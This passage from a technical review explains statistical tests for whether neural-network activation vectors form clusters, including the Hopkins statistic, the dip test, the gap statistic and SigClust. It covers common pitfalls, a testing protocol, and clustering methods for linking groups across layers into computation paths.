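A significant H rules out uniform scatter within the box, but the cause can be the shape of the data rather than clusters. Wright scattered 250 points uniformly in a square and found a median H of 0.51. He then kept only the points inside a circle that touched the sides of the square. The points were still uniform within the circle, but H rose to 0.75 because some of the random comparison points landed in the empty corners.

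*Mixed Data Clustering Survey and Challenges* (2025) warns that data can also score highly when they all form one very dense cluster. *Fast-VAT* (2025) gives an example of a misleading score. Its Spotify data scored 0.87, higher than the 0.81 of the iris data, which contain three species of flower. But a picture of the distances between the Spotify points had no clear structure. K-means produced what the article calls "forced clusters", and DBSCAN, an algorithm that leaves isolated points ungrouped, labelled most of the data as noise. Artificial data that looked like two concentric rings scored only 0.74, but DBSCAN separated the rings perfectly.

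Wright sometimes treats the two conclusions as one. He recalculated H for nine data sets from Adolfsson and colleagues' study, and the version with the exponent gave significant results more often. He counts these results as correct detections of clusters because the variables in several of the sets are correlated. Correlation does contradict uniform scatter, but correlated data need not form clusters. Taller trees usually have thicker trunks, for example, and a plot of height against girth can be one long cloud without any gap. Wright acknowledges elsewhere in the article that measurements of this kind violate the null hypothesis from the start. Activations of different units are often correlated too, so the same problem arises in network layers.

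### The dip test

Other tests check for gaps between groups of points. If the points form two tight groups that are far apart, the distances between pairs are short within a group and long between groups, so a histogram of the distances has two peaks, called modes. For 100 inputs in two groups of 50, 2,450 of the 4,950 pairs are within groups and 2,500 are between them. The histogram for a single round cloud of points usually has one mode.

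Hartigan's dip test, from 1985, measures how far a list of numbers is from having a single mode. Let F(x) be the share of the numbers that are no larger than x. The dip is

dip = min over G of maxₓ |F(x) − G(x)|,

where G ranges over the cumulative distributions with one mode. The null hypothesis is that the numbers come from such a distribution. The standard p-value is the share of uniform samples of the same size that have at least as large a dip. Uniform data serve as the reference because a flat distribution is on the border between one mode and several. (Adolfsson and colleagues describe the dip as the distance to the closest uniform distribution, which mixes up these two steps.)

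The dip test takes a single list of numbers, so a researcher first has to reduce the vectors to one. Researchers usually use the pairwise distances or the first principal component, which is each point's position along the direction in which the data vary most. The pairwise distances keep information from every dimension, but their number grows with the square of the number of inputs, and 10,000 inputs have almost 50 million pairs. For large data sets, *On the Strength of Linear Relaxations in Ordered Optimization* (2025) instead applies the dip test to a one-dimensional projection chosen to preserve the distances as well as possible.

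The number of modes can differ from the number of clusters. Three clusters at similar distances from each other give two modes, one for short distances within clusters and one for long distances between them. Many small clusters are harder to detect because, with k clusters of equal size, only about one pair in k lies within a cluster. With 100 clusters, the short distances are about 1% of the total and form a very small peak.

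The standard p-value also assumes that the pairwise distances are independent, but they aren't, because each input contributes to many of them. *An Aposteriorical Clusterability Criterion for k-Means++ and Simplicity of Clustering* (2017) argues that the distances can have several modes even when the data have no cluster structure. A significant dip is better evidence of groups than a high H, but it still needs to be checked against the points themselves.

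Silverman's test has the same null hypothesis as the dip test. It finds the smallest amount of smoothing that leaves the histogram with only one mode. If that amount is unusually large, the separate peaks are probably real.

### Comparing k-means with a null model

The gap statistic and SigClust instead run k-means on both the real data and simulated data with no clusters, then compare how tightly it groups the points in each.

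Robert Tibshirani, Guenther Walther and Trevor Hastie proposed the gap statistic in 2001. Let W_k be the sum of squared distances from the points to their cluster centres when k-means forms k clusters. Then

Gap(k) = average log W_k for the simulated data − log W_k for the real data,

where the simulated data are uniform over the same box. For points spread evenly along a line, going from one cluster to two divides W by 4, so log W falls by 1.39. If the same step divides W by 100 in the real data, log W falls by 4.61, and the gap grows by 3.22. The usual rule chooses the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k + 1) minus an allowance for simulation error. Because k can be 1, the method can report that there are no separate clusters, which k-means alone cannot do. It shares the uniform null model with the Hopkins statistic, though, and so inherits the problem with data that fill their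 box unevenly. It also depends on k-means, which handles long or curved groups poorly.

SigClust, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2008, replaces the uniform null model with a single Gaussian distribution, which may be stretched in any direction. *Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit* (2019) sets out the procedure. K-means with k = 2 divides the data, and the test statistic is the cluster index:

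CI = (squared distances to the two cluster centres) / (squared distances to the overall mean).

The researcher fits one Gaussian to the data, draws many simulated data sets from it, and splits each with k-means, as with the real data. The p-value is the share of simulated sets with a lower CI than the real data. The simulation is essential because even a perfect Gaussian on a line has a CI of about 0.36. A spherical Gaussian in 512 dimensions has a CI of about 0.999, since a single cut reduces the spread along only one direction.

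Uniform data on a line have a CI of 0.25, lower than the 0.36 of a Gaussian, so with enough points SigClust rejects its Gaussian null hypothesis for data that the Hopkins statistic treats as structureless. The Hopkins statistic, in turn, can reject a single Gaussian, because few points fall in the corners of its box. *Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data* (2015) notes that distributions with heavy tails, which produce more extreme values than a Gaussian, may also fail to count as one cluster. ReLU activations are never negative and often zero, so they cannot be exactly Gaussian. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) proposes a null model with one mode but no fixed shape, which suits such data better.

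SigClust can also miss a small cluster next to a large one. K-means tends to cut the large cluster in half, which separates the data no better than cutting a single Gaussian would. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) attempts to correct this. The Gaussian is also hard to fit in high dimensions. With 512 units, its covariance matrix, which records how the units vary together, has 131,328 separate entries. Researchers either simplify the estimate, as in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013), or reduce the dimension first, as in the SigClust-MDS method described in *Consistency of Lloyd's Algorithm Under Perturbations* (2023).

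### Silhouette scores

The silhouette score is a common measure of clustering quality. For each point i, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

s(i) = (b − a) / max(a, b).

If a = 1 and b = 4, the silhouette is 0.75. A point that is closer to another cluster than to its own has a negative value. The score for the whole clustering is the average over all points and lies between −1 and 1. Guazzone gives a common scale on which a score above 0.70 means strong structure, 0.50 to 0.70 plausible structure, 0.25 to 0.50 weak structure, and anything lower a lack of structure.

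The silhouette formula requires a partition, so it can compare two clusters with three but cannot compare either with no clusters. Data without structure can also score well. For example, points spread evenly along a line and cut in the middle have an average silhouette of 0.63, which counts as plausible on the scale. To turn the score into a test, a researcher has to cluster simulated datasets from a null model in the same way and show that the real data score higher than nearly all of them.

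### Which test suits which data?

Adolfsson and colleagues compared nine ways of testing for clusters. They simulated 1,000 data sets of each of 31 kinds and counted how often each test reported clusters at the 5% level. They excluded methods tied to one clustering algorithm, so the results don't cover the gap statistic or SigClust. The table shows how often four of the tests reported clusters, as a percentage of data sets.

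| Data | Dip test, distances | Silverman's test, distances | Hopkins | Dip test, first principal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian, 2 dimensions | 0.0 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 0.1 |
| One Gaussian, 50 dimensions | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| One large Gaussian and one outlier | 0.0 | 97.5 | 100 | 0.1 |
| One heavy-tailed cluster | 0.7 | 57.3 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| Two overlapping clusters, 50 dimensions | 100 | 100 | 44.5 | 100 |
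| One circle | 1.0 | 30.9 | 83.7 | 90.9 |
| Two concentric circles | 100 | 100 | 87.3 | 32.2 |
| Two parallel lines | 100 | 88.9 | 100 | 0.0 |

Every test almost always found clusters that were well separated and roughly round, but results differed in harder cases. One distant point among 251 was enough to make the Hopkins statistic and Silverman's test indicate clusters, while the dip tests were unaffected. Adolfsson and colleagues regard neither behaviour as wrong, since some applications need to find very small groups. For computation paths, a test that reacts to a single unusual input is a poor way to tell whether most inputs follow a few routes.

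Projecting onto the first principal component fails to separate the parallel lines because they are longer than the gap between them. The direction of greatest variation therefore runs along the lines, and their projections overlap. Groups of activation vectors would overlap in the same way if they differed in a direction that contributes little to the total variation. The dip test on pairwise distances was the only method that found the separate circles and lines and also rarely reported clusters in a single circle or line.

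The Hopkins results need correction. Wright's recalculations suggest that Adolfsson and colleagues used the version without the exponent but took their cut-offs from the Beta distribution. This would explain why the test never reported clusters for one Gaussian in 50 dimensions and often missed two overlapping Gaussians. The version with the exponent would detect clusters more often, but it would probably also give more false positives, because a Gaussian isn't uniform.

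On real data, the dip test on distances agreed with what was already known. It found clusters in the iris data and in the eruption times of the Old Faithful geyser, which have two known groups, and none in five data sets without known groups. It took about 0.01 seconds for the 272 geyser eruptions, compared with almost 10 seconds for Silverman's test on the same distances. *clusterability* (Neville, Brownstein and Ackerman, 2026) provides both tests as free software.

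These results support the dip test on pairwise distances as a general first choice, with the Hopkins statistic as a weaker check for any departure from uniform scatter. But the simulations covered at most 50 dimensions and 251 points, and Adolfsson and colleagues call for more work on data with many more dimensions than points. *Clusterability-Based Assessment of Potentially Noisy Views for Multi-View Clustering* (2026) describes the Hopkins statistic as potentially unstable in high dimensions. For a layer with hundreds or thousands of units, a researcher can measure a test's false-positive rate by running it on simulated data that has no groups but the same number of inputs and units.

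## When does a layer pass the test without having clusters?

The shape of the data can raise the Hopkins statistic even when there are no clusters. This is especially likely for a network layer, because its activation vectors usually fill only a small part of the box from which the random comparison points come.

### Points on a diagonal

Suppose that 100 points lie at uniformly random positions along the diagonal of a unit square. The diagonal has length √2, or about 1.414. For n random points on a line of length L, the mean distance to the nearest neighbour is about L/(2n), which here is 0.007. The comparison points come from the whole square. A point (x, y) is |x − y|/√2 from the diagonal, and |x − y| averages 1/3, so a comparison point is on average 0.236 from the diagonal and only slightly further from the nearest data point. The plain form of the statistic is therefore about

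H = 0.236 / (0.236 + 0.007) = 0.97.

The form with the exponent gives an H of about 0.999. By any common rule this is strong evidence of clusters, but the points have no groups. If the same points lay along the horizontal axis, the box would shrink to the line and H would fall to about 0.5. Guazzone warns more generally that the same data can look random or non-random depending on the size of the region used for the comparison.

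The dip test on pairwise distances avoids this mistake. Among random points on a line, longer distances are progressively less common, so the histogram of distances has one mode.

### Why layers resemble the diagonal

If a few properties of the input determine most of a layer's activations, the points lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the layer has units. The number of dimensions of that surface is the intrinsic dimension. One definition, the pointwise dimension, is

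d(x) = lim log μ(B(x, r)) / log r as r → 0,

where μ(B(x, r)) is the share of the data within distance r of x. Halving the radius divides that share by 2 on a line and by 1,024 on a ten-dimensional surface. A common estimator, TwoNN, compares the distances from each point to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. The logarithm of their ratio averages 1/d, so an average of 0.1 gives an estimate of 10 dimensions.

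*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) used such estimators and found that common image collections have a very low intrinsic dimension compared with the number of pixels per image. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that a layer cannot increase intrinsic dimension if it stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor. This covers linear and convolutional layers, ReLU, pooling and the usual forms of normalisation. So if the images occupy few dimensions, their activations in every such layer do too, however many units it has.

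The dimension estimates are less reliable. Schulte and Rügamer show that the usual estimators underestimate the dimension, and that the error grows drastically as the true dimension increases. Most studies also report that the estimate rises over the early layers, which the true dimension cannot do. For example, *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that ReLU multiplied the estimate by 1.16 on average. Low estimates for images may therefore also be partly an artefact, although Pope and colleagues checked their tools on artificial images whose dimension they could control.

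The Hopkins statistic has this problem whatever the exact number, because correlated units are enough to leave most of the box empty. In many dimensions, even a perfectly round cloud leaves most of its box empty. The circle in Wright's example filled 79% of its square and raised H to 0.75, but a ball in ten dimensions fills only 0.25% of its box.

A real layer can be low-dimensional and have no groups. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) estimated how densely the activation vectors of ImageNet photographs are packed in ResNet152, a deep image classifier, and found a single density peak at layer 34. The Hopkins statistic would probably still be high there, because the vectors in such layers occupy far fewer dimensions than there are units.

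### Clusters that distances hide

High dimension can also cause the opposite error, where a test misses real clusters. Points become almost equally distant from one another as the number of features grows, which *A Practical Guide to Sparse k-Means Clustering for Studying Molecular Development* notes for gene data. Suppose 512 units vary independently, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two inputs then averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of 64, so the distances themselves vary by only about 3%.

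Suppose the inputs form two equal groups whose averages differ by six standard deviations in one unit. A histogram of that unit would show two clear peaks. But the squared distance between inputs from different groups is on average only 36 larger than between inputs from the same group, so the histogram of distances has one mode and the dip test does not detect the groups. The groups would have to be about 11 standard deviations apart to produce a second mode. This problem is smaller when units are correlated, because it depends on the number of directions in which the data vary substantially.

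*Sparse clusterability* (Laborde, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) tested for clusters in simulated data with up to 50,000 features. The dip test almost never found clusters in data with only one group, and in most scenarios the power of tests based on principal components barely changed with the number of features. However, the simulated clusters were two-dimensional data projected into a larger space, so they lay on a plane, where the problem just described doesn't arise.

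In their real data, the dip test on pairwise distances gave p = 1.00 for gene activity in 801 tumours of five types. On the first principal component, the dip test gave p = 0.051 and Silverman's test gave p close to zero. For 7,856 blood cells of several known types, the dip test gave p = 0.92 on distances but was highly significant on the first component. The dip test on distances therefore guards well against finding false clusters in a layer, but a negative result is weak evidence that there are none. It helps to also run the test on several principal components, unless the groups differ in a direction with little variation.

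### Outliers, zeros and unequal scales

If one extreme activation makes the box ten times longer in each of two dimensions, about 99% of the comparison points land in empty space. This explains why a single distant point was enough to make the Hopkins statistic falsely indicate clusters in Adolfsson and colleagues' simulations. Researchers can trim the box, for example at the 1st and 99th percentiles, and align it with the principal components. Alignment fixes the problem for data that lie along a diagonal, but not for data that form a ring or a curved surface. It is safer to compare H with its values on simulated data without clusters, with the box drawn in the same way.

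ReLU can also give a unit's activations two modes when its weighted sums have only one. Suppose the sums follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. ReLU turns the lowest 16% into exactly zero, and the remaining values still peak at 1. With a few thousand inputs, the dip test would detect the two modes. The unit does output zero for some inputs, but sums of −0.1 and 0.1 are close together and have almost the same effect on the next layer. Testing the sums before the ReLU removes the artificial mode, but it also counts differences among negative sums that the network discards.

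Units can also differ greatly in scale. If one unit has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 511 have a standard deviation of 1, that unit accounts for 95% of the average squared distance, so the test in effect covers only that unit. Measures of dimension have the same weakness. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) notes that multiplying one coordinate by a large factor makes data appear one-dimensional. Dividing each unit's values by their standard deviation solves this but magnifies units that are almost always zero. If a unit gives the same positive value for one input in 1,000 and zero for the rest, rescaling puts that input almost 32 standard deviations from the unit's average. Researchers can drop such units or report results with and without rescaling.

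### Patches and tokens from the same input

An image split into 14 × 14 patches gives 196 vectors per layer, so fifty images give 9,800 points but only 50 independent inputs. Patches of the same sky or wall have similar vectors, so each image can form its own clump. Nearest-neighbour distances shrink, H rises, and the p-value is far too small because the test treats all 9,800 points as independent. Tokens from the same document cause the same problem.

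The simplest remedy is to keep one vector per input, such as an average or the vector at one randomly chosen position. For language models, Schulte and Rügamer used the vector at the last token of each of 10,000 prompts, which can carry information about all the text before it. Keeping one vector per input leaves fewer points and may miss routes that differ between parts of the same input. A researcher who needs every position can instead resample whole images or documents, so the uncertainty reflects the number of independent inputs.

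### Reducing the dimension before the test

Researchers often reduce the dimension before testing for clusters. *Mixed Data Clustering Survey and Challenges* calculates the Hopkins statistic after such a step, and the comparisons in *Clusterability test for categorical data* (2023) include dip tests on data reduced to one dimension with t-SNE or UMAP. Principal component analysis (PCA) is relatively safe because it only projects the points, so a single Gaussian cloud stays a single Gaussian cloud, although projection can hide real groups. t-SNE and UMAP move points to keep near neighbours together and do not preserve the sizes of gaps, so they can break one continuous cloud into separate groups. A test on their output needs a comparison with simulated data that went through the same reduction with the same settings. Even then, confirming any groups in the original space is wise.

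Searching for a projection that separates the inputs is even riskier. With 300 inputs and 512 units, however the inputs are divided into two groups, there is almost always a direction along which each group collapses to its own single value. A researcher can detect this by choosing the projection on half of the inputs and testing it on the other half, which will not fall into the same two groups unless the groups are real. But held-out data cannot correct for the overall shape of the point cloud, because the new inputs lie along the same diagonal or curve.

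### Testing many layers

Two tests on each of 24 layers make 48 tests. If no layer has clusters, an average of 2.4 tests will still be significant at the 5% level, and if the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would be 91%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning experiment that found apparent social responses in a dead fish, used 300 sentences from film reviews as inputs to BERT, a language model, with completely random weights. Without correction for multiple tests, several principal components in its layers correlated significantly with whether the review was positive.

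The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so here each p-value would have to be below 0.05/48, or about 0.001. This needs many simulations. The p-value from B simulated data sets is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1),

where k is the number of simulated sets with a statistic at least as large as the real one. It can never be lower than 1/(B + 1), so a corrected threshold of 0.05/48 requires at least 959 simulations.

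Researchers can instead put the layers on a common scale, record the largest result across all layers in each simulation, and compare these maxima with the largest real result. This accounts for the similarity between neighbouring layers, but only if each simulation covers the whole network. Researchers can also reduce the number of tests by choosing the layer in advance. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recordings of brain activity, did not select a layer for any of its main results after seeing the scores.

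### Choosing a null model

"No clusters" has many possible meanings, and each null model fits a different one.

| Comparison | What it preserves | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform points in a box | The range of each unit | Do the vectors depart from uniform scatter? |
| Independently permuted units | Each unit's values, including zeros | Do the units vary together? |
| Gaussian with matched covariance | Averages, variances and correlations | Is there structure beyond one elliptical cloud? |
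| Matched Gaussian followed by ReLU | Correlations between the sums, and the zeros they produce | Is there structure beyond one cloud cut off at zero? |
| Untrained network | The inputs and the architecture | Did training add structure? |
| Raw inputs | The inputs alone | Was the structure present before the network? |

Permuting units independently means shuffling each column of the activation table separately. In the diagonal example, this breaks the link between x and y and spreads the points over the whole square, so H drops to about 0.5 and the real value looks exceptional. The difference shows only that x and y vary together, which can happen without clusters. A Gaussian with matched covariance is a better comparison here. Its simulated points also lie on the diagonal and score almost as highly as the real ones, so the high H is no longer evidence of clusters.

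A single curved or skewed group can also differ from the Gaussian. For ReLU activations, it is better to fit the Gaussian to the weighted sums and then apply ReLU to the simulated values. Estimating the covariance takes many inputs. With 300 inputs and 512 units, an unadjusted estimate confines the simulated points to at most 299 dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 100,000 tokens to estimate the covariance of vectors in language models, though for a different purpose.

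*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating a layer's vectors and randomising the weights of a single block. Rotation cannot serve as a null model for the dip test on distances, because it leaves every Euclidean distance unchanged and the test would give the same result. Randomising only the layer under study is more useful, because it shows whether that layer's own weights add to the structure it receives from earlier layers.

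Running the test on the raw inputs as well shows whether the network may have passed on groups that already existed. H for pixels can't be compared directly with H for activations, because the dimensions and distances differ, so each needs its own simulated null data. Pixel distances can miss groups that are obvious to a person, so finding no clusters in the pixels doesn't prove that the network created the clusters in its activations.

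### Why an untrained network matters

An untrained network still sends similar inputs to similar vectors, so a method may find plausible structure in a network that has learned nothing. Work on sparse autoencoders shows how strong this effect can be. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild another network's activation vectors from a few active features at a time, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning.

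Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. A separate language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, and the score measured how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores were near chance only in a control that replaced each token's input vector with fresh random noise every time the token occurred. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

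However, the features from the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from the trained models covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. Vectors in an untrained transformer could likewise form groups by token without any learned routes. Random weights may even sharpen groups. When Heap and colleagues passed star-shaped artificial data through a small random network, fewer points lay between the arms afterwards.

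How the weights are randomised also matters. Random models whose weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones resembled the trained model more than the model with its original starting weights did. Comparing the trained model only with its starting weights may therefore make an effect of weight size look like an effect of learning.

Some methods do separate trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for 175 features in each of three language models. With random weights, no features reached the required score in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in Mistral 7B. It used only one set of random weights per model, which is risky because results from untrained networks can vary strongly with the random seed. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) found such variation when it measured a different kind of structure in very small networks. In one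 architecture, five of the twelve structures from untrained networks were larger than their trained counterparts.

The clusters in a trained network can still be real if an untrained network has them too, but their presence in both weakens the claim that training produced them. Similar results for the two networks can also mean that the measurement is insensitive. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a simple model predicted the drug-likeness of molecules almost equally well from the vectors of trained and untrained networks, with scores of 0.586 and 0.581, even though only the trained network could generate useful molecules.

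### A testing protocol

The following procedure combines these checks.

1. Choose the layers, encoding, distance measure and tests before seeing any results, and state whether the claim is that the layer has clusters or that training created them.
2. Collect a few thousand independent inputs, with one vector from each. Remove duplicates and units that never vary.
3. Divide the inputs into two halves. Use one half to settle the scaling, fit the principal components and decide how many to keep, then fix these choices.
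4. On the other half, run the dip test on the pairwise distances and on each chosen component. The software by Neville and colleagues can calculate it. If H is also of interest, report its exponent and how the box was drawn.
5. Simulate data from a Gaussian with matched covariance, applying ReLU if the encoding consists of activations. Use the same number of inputs and the same processing as for the real data. Calculate p-values from these simulations instead of using the standard dip p-value.
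6. Correct for the number of layers, components and tests.
7. Plant two groups in the simulated data, move them gradually apart, and find the smallest separation that the test detects in at least 80% of runs. If it detects only enormous gaps, a negative result means little.
8. Repeat the tests on the raw inputs and on at least 20 untrained networks with different seeds. With 20, the trained network's statistic must exceed all of theirs to give a p-value below 0.05.
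9. If only H is high, report that the vectors are not uniformly scattered. If the dip test is also significant against the simulated data, report evidence of groups and run a clustering algorithm. Attribute the groups to training only if they are also stronger than in the untrained networks.

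## How are clusters found and joined into paths across layers?

If the tests show evidence of groups in a layer, the researcher next works out which inputs belong together. Clustering algorithms define clusters differently, so one may divide a layer's inputs into 20 groups where another finds a single group and leaves the other inputs unlabelled. To get a path for each input, the researcher then links the groups in each layer to those in the next.

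### What each algorithm counts as a cluster

K-means defines a cluster as the set of points closer to one centre than to any other. The boundary between two clusters is flat and lies halfway between their centres, whether or not the data have a gap there. Because the algorithm minimises squared distances, it tends to produce compact groups of similar width, and it may split one broad group while merging two small ones. K-means is practical for layer data because a researcher who stores the centres can label any later input by finding the nearest one, although even a very unusual input will get a label.

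A Gaussian mixture model treats the vectors as samples from K bell-shaped clouds. The density at a point x is

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ),

where πₖ is the share of inputs in cloud k, and N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) is a Gaussian density with mean μₖ and covariance matrix Cₖ. The probability that x belongs to cloud k is πₖ N(x; μₖ, Cₖ) / p(x), so an input between two clouds might be 60% in one and 40% in the other. The clouds can be stretched and can overlap, but they are hard to fit to a wide layer. Each needs its own covariance matrix. If a ReLU unit is zero for every input in a cloud, the variance in that direction is zero and the fit breaks down. The model may also use several clouds to cover one curved group.

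HDBSCAN defines a cluster as a region where points are packed more densely than in the space around it. It works as follows:

1. For each point, find the core distance, which is the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour. It is small where points are dense.
2. Replace the distance between points a and b with max(core(a), core(b), d(a, b)). If two points are 2 apart but one has a core distance of 4, they now count as 4 apart. This moves isolated points away from everything else.
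3. Join all the points into a tree using the shortest possible links, then remove the links one by one, starting with the longest.
4. When a group breaks in two, treat the parts as new clusters only if both have at least the minimum cluster size. If only one does, it continues as the old cluster, and the points in the smaller part become noise.
5. Choose the final clusters from this hierarchy.

The last step commonly uses one of two rules. The "excess of mass" rule favors clusters that persist over a wide range of densities, and the "leaf" rule takes the smallest clusters, at the ends of the branches. HDBSCAN doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance and can find curved clusters. In a wide layer, though, distances between points become so similar that there may be hardly any dense regions.

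Density-peak clustering, which Alex Rodriguez and Alessandro Laio introduced in 2014, finds clusters at local maxima of density. It calculates the density around each point and the distance to the nearest point with a higher density. A cluster centre has high values for both. Every other point takes the label of its nearest denser neighbour. The researcher has to decide which peaks are high enough to count, since density estimates from a few thousand inputs contain many small peaks by chance. Doimo found a single density peak in an early layer of ResNet152 with an approach of this kind.

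Spectral clustering, which Filan and colleagues applied to a graph of units, also works on a graph of inputs. Each input is a node, and similar inputs have strong links. The algorithm looks for groups with few links between them by calculating k eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph. The eigenvectors give each input k new coordinates, and k-means groups the inputs by these coordinates. The method can separate two concentric rings, which plain k-means cannot. But it returns k groups from any data. It can also require a lot of memory, since a full similarity matrix for 10,000 inputs has 100 million entries.

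K-means remains popular for tracing paths partly because it is less computationally demanding. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) found that spectral, hierarchical and DBSCAN clustering were too computationally demanding for a large image transformer.

### Choosing the number of clusters

The total squared distance in k-means normally falls with each added cluster and reaches zero when every input has its own, so the fit alone cannot determine k. The gap statistic and silhouette scores are common ways to choose it. For Gaussian mixtures, researchers often minimise the Bayesian information criterion,

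BIC = q log n − 2 log L,

where q is the number of adjustable parameters, n the number of inputs and L the likelihood of the data under the model. With 512 units and unrestricted covariances, each extra cloud adds 131,841 parameters, so it has to improve the fit enormously to be worth including.

Researchers who trace paths often choose k to help describe the network rather than to estimate how many groups a layer has. In *PathFinder*, İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022) recommend starting with a large k, because unnecessary subdivisions do less harm than forcing different activations into one cluster. Kroeger and Bindschaedler increase k until the labels stop getting much better at predicting the network's output.

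In hierarchical clustering, the number of clusters depends on a distance threshold. The agglomerative form starts with every input as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest pair until no two clusters are within the threshold. In *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Wulff, Lanza and colleagues (2026) applied this method to GR00T N1.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They collected 24,000 vectors per layer and compared four ways of preparing them. The table gives averages across layers.

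| Vectors | Clusters | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15,704 | 0.08 |
| Weighted | 3,835 | 0.14 |
| Original, after PCA | 26 | 0.13 |
| Weighted, after PCA | 7 | 0.16 |

With the original vectors, the average cluster contained about 1.5 inputs. Using PCA to reduce the vectors to 100 dimensions lowered the number of clusters to 26. The thresholds also varied between parts of the network, so these counts partly reflect the settings. The weighting that Wulff and colleagues present as an improvement to the clustering also changes which vectors they cluster. The original vectors come from the part of the model that generates movements, while the weighted ones come from the part that processes images and text, with more weight on the tokens that the movement layers attended to. Even the best silhouette score is below 0.25, which indicates a lack of structure on Guazzone's scale.

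### Noise points and minimum cluster size

In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) describe a neural activation pattern as a group of inputs with similar activations across a whole layer. To find these patterns in convolutional networks, they usually averaged each channel over its positions, divided it by its largest absolute value, and ran HDBSCAN with the leaf rule and a minimum cluster size of five. They chose HDBSCAN because nobody knows in advance how many concepts a layer has learned.

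Many of the patterns were easy to recognise. In the first layer of a network trained on MNIST, separate patterns contained 1s that leaned left, leaned right or stood straight. In a late layer of ResNet50 V2, an ImageNet classifier, one pattern showed people holding fish. Almost all the training photographs of tench, a species of fish, show this scene, so the network may have learned the setting as well as the fish. Eight machine-learning practitioners who saw some of the image groups without labels mostly gave them similar names. Their agreement shows that people can see a common theme within the groups, but not that the network treats the groups separately.

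Bäuerle and colleagues did not report how many inputs HDBSCAN left unlabelled. Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, repeated the procedure on ResNet-50 with up to 12,832 ImageNet photographs and found that it left 73% to 95% of them unlabelled. The patterns therefore described only a small part of what the layers did. Setting the minimum cluster size to three and using the excess-of-mass rule each reduced the number of unlabelled images.

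More inputs also produced more patterns in most layers. Extra data can reveal finer groups that are real, but it also makes it more likely that five points will fall close together by chance. Running HDBSCAN on simulated data without groups would show how many patterns to expect by chance.

### A layer with a continuum instead of clusters

Tuononen and colleagues were mainly interested in DeepRx, a convolutional network that recovers transmitted bits from a noisy radio signal. They changed most steps of the earlier method. For each channel, they recorded the estimated distribution of activations at ten points instead of a single average. They then compared inputs using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two distributions differ.

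They judged the clusters in three ways:

- Persistence measures how long a cluster survives as HDBSCAN raises the density it requires.
- The density-based clustering validation index (DBCV) compares the sparsest part of each cluster with the gap to its nearest neighbour. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values mean better separation.
- The last check used unfamiliar signals, whose echoes were spread over much longer times than any in training. Good clusters should leave these signals unlabelled.

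With the original settings, 59% to 97% of the signals were not assigned to any cluster. When the researchers adjusted the settings to label as many signals as possible, nearly all fell into one cluster, and both persistence and DBCV were close to zero. A two-dimensional UMAP plot showed a continuous band ordered by signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the signal relative to the background noise. This is consistent with conventional receivers, which adjust gradually to noise rather than switch between separate modes. UMAP is more likely to break up a continuous cloud than to join separate groups, so the plot supports their conclusion that the layer has no strong clusters.

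The revised method was better at keeping unfamiliar signals out of clusters. It clustered only two of them, while the original method clustered 15.6%. But it also clustered fewer of the familiar signals, 79.0% compared with 91.8%. Tuononen and colleagues take these results as indirect support for the quality of the clustering. However, when one cluster holds almost everything, this check only shows whether a new signal falls inside that cluster, not whether the cluster contains separate groups.

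### Stability under resampling

If clusters are real, they should reappear in a different sample of inputs. One way to check is to draw two random subsets, each with 80% of the inputs, cluster them separately and compare the labels of the inputs that are in both. The numbering of the clusters is arbitrary, so the comparison uses pairs of inputs. The Rand index is the share of pairs on which the two results agree, either by putting both inputs in the same cluster or by separating them. The adjusted Rand index corrects for chance:

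ARI = (Rand index − expected value) / (maximum value − expected value).

For example, suppose one run groups four inputs as {a, b} and {c, d}, and another groups them as {a, b, c} and {d}. The two groupings agree on three of the six pairs, so the Rand index is 0.5. That is the value expected by chance for clusters of these sizes, so the adjusted index is 0. It would be 1 if the groupings were identical.

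Unstable clusters are a warning sign, but clusters can also be stable when the data has no real groups. If points are spread evenly along a line, k-means with k = 2 cuts near the middle in almost every sample, so the clusters are very stable even though there is no gap between them. If the points form a round cloud, the direction of the cut changes from sample to sample. Stability can therefore reflect the overall shape of the data. As with the other tests, a researcher can compare the result with the stability of clusters found in simulated data that has no groups.

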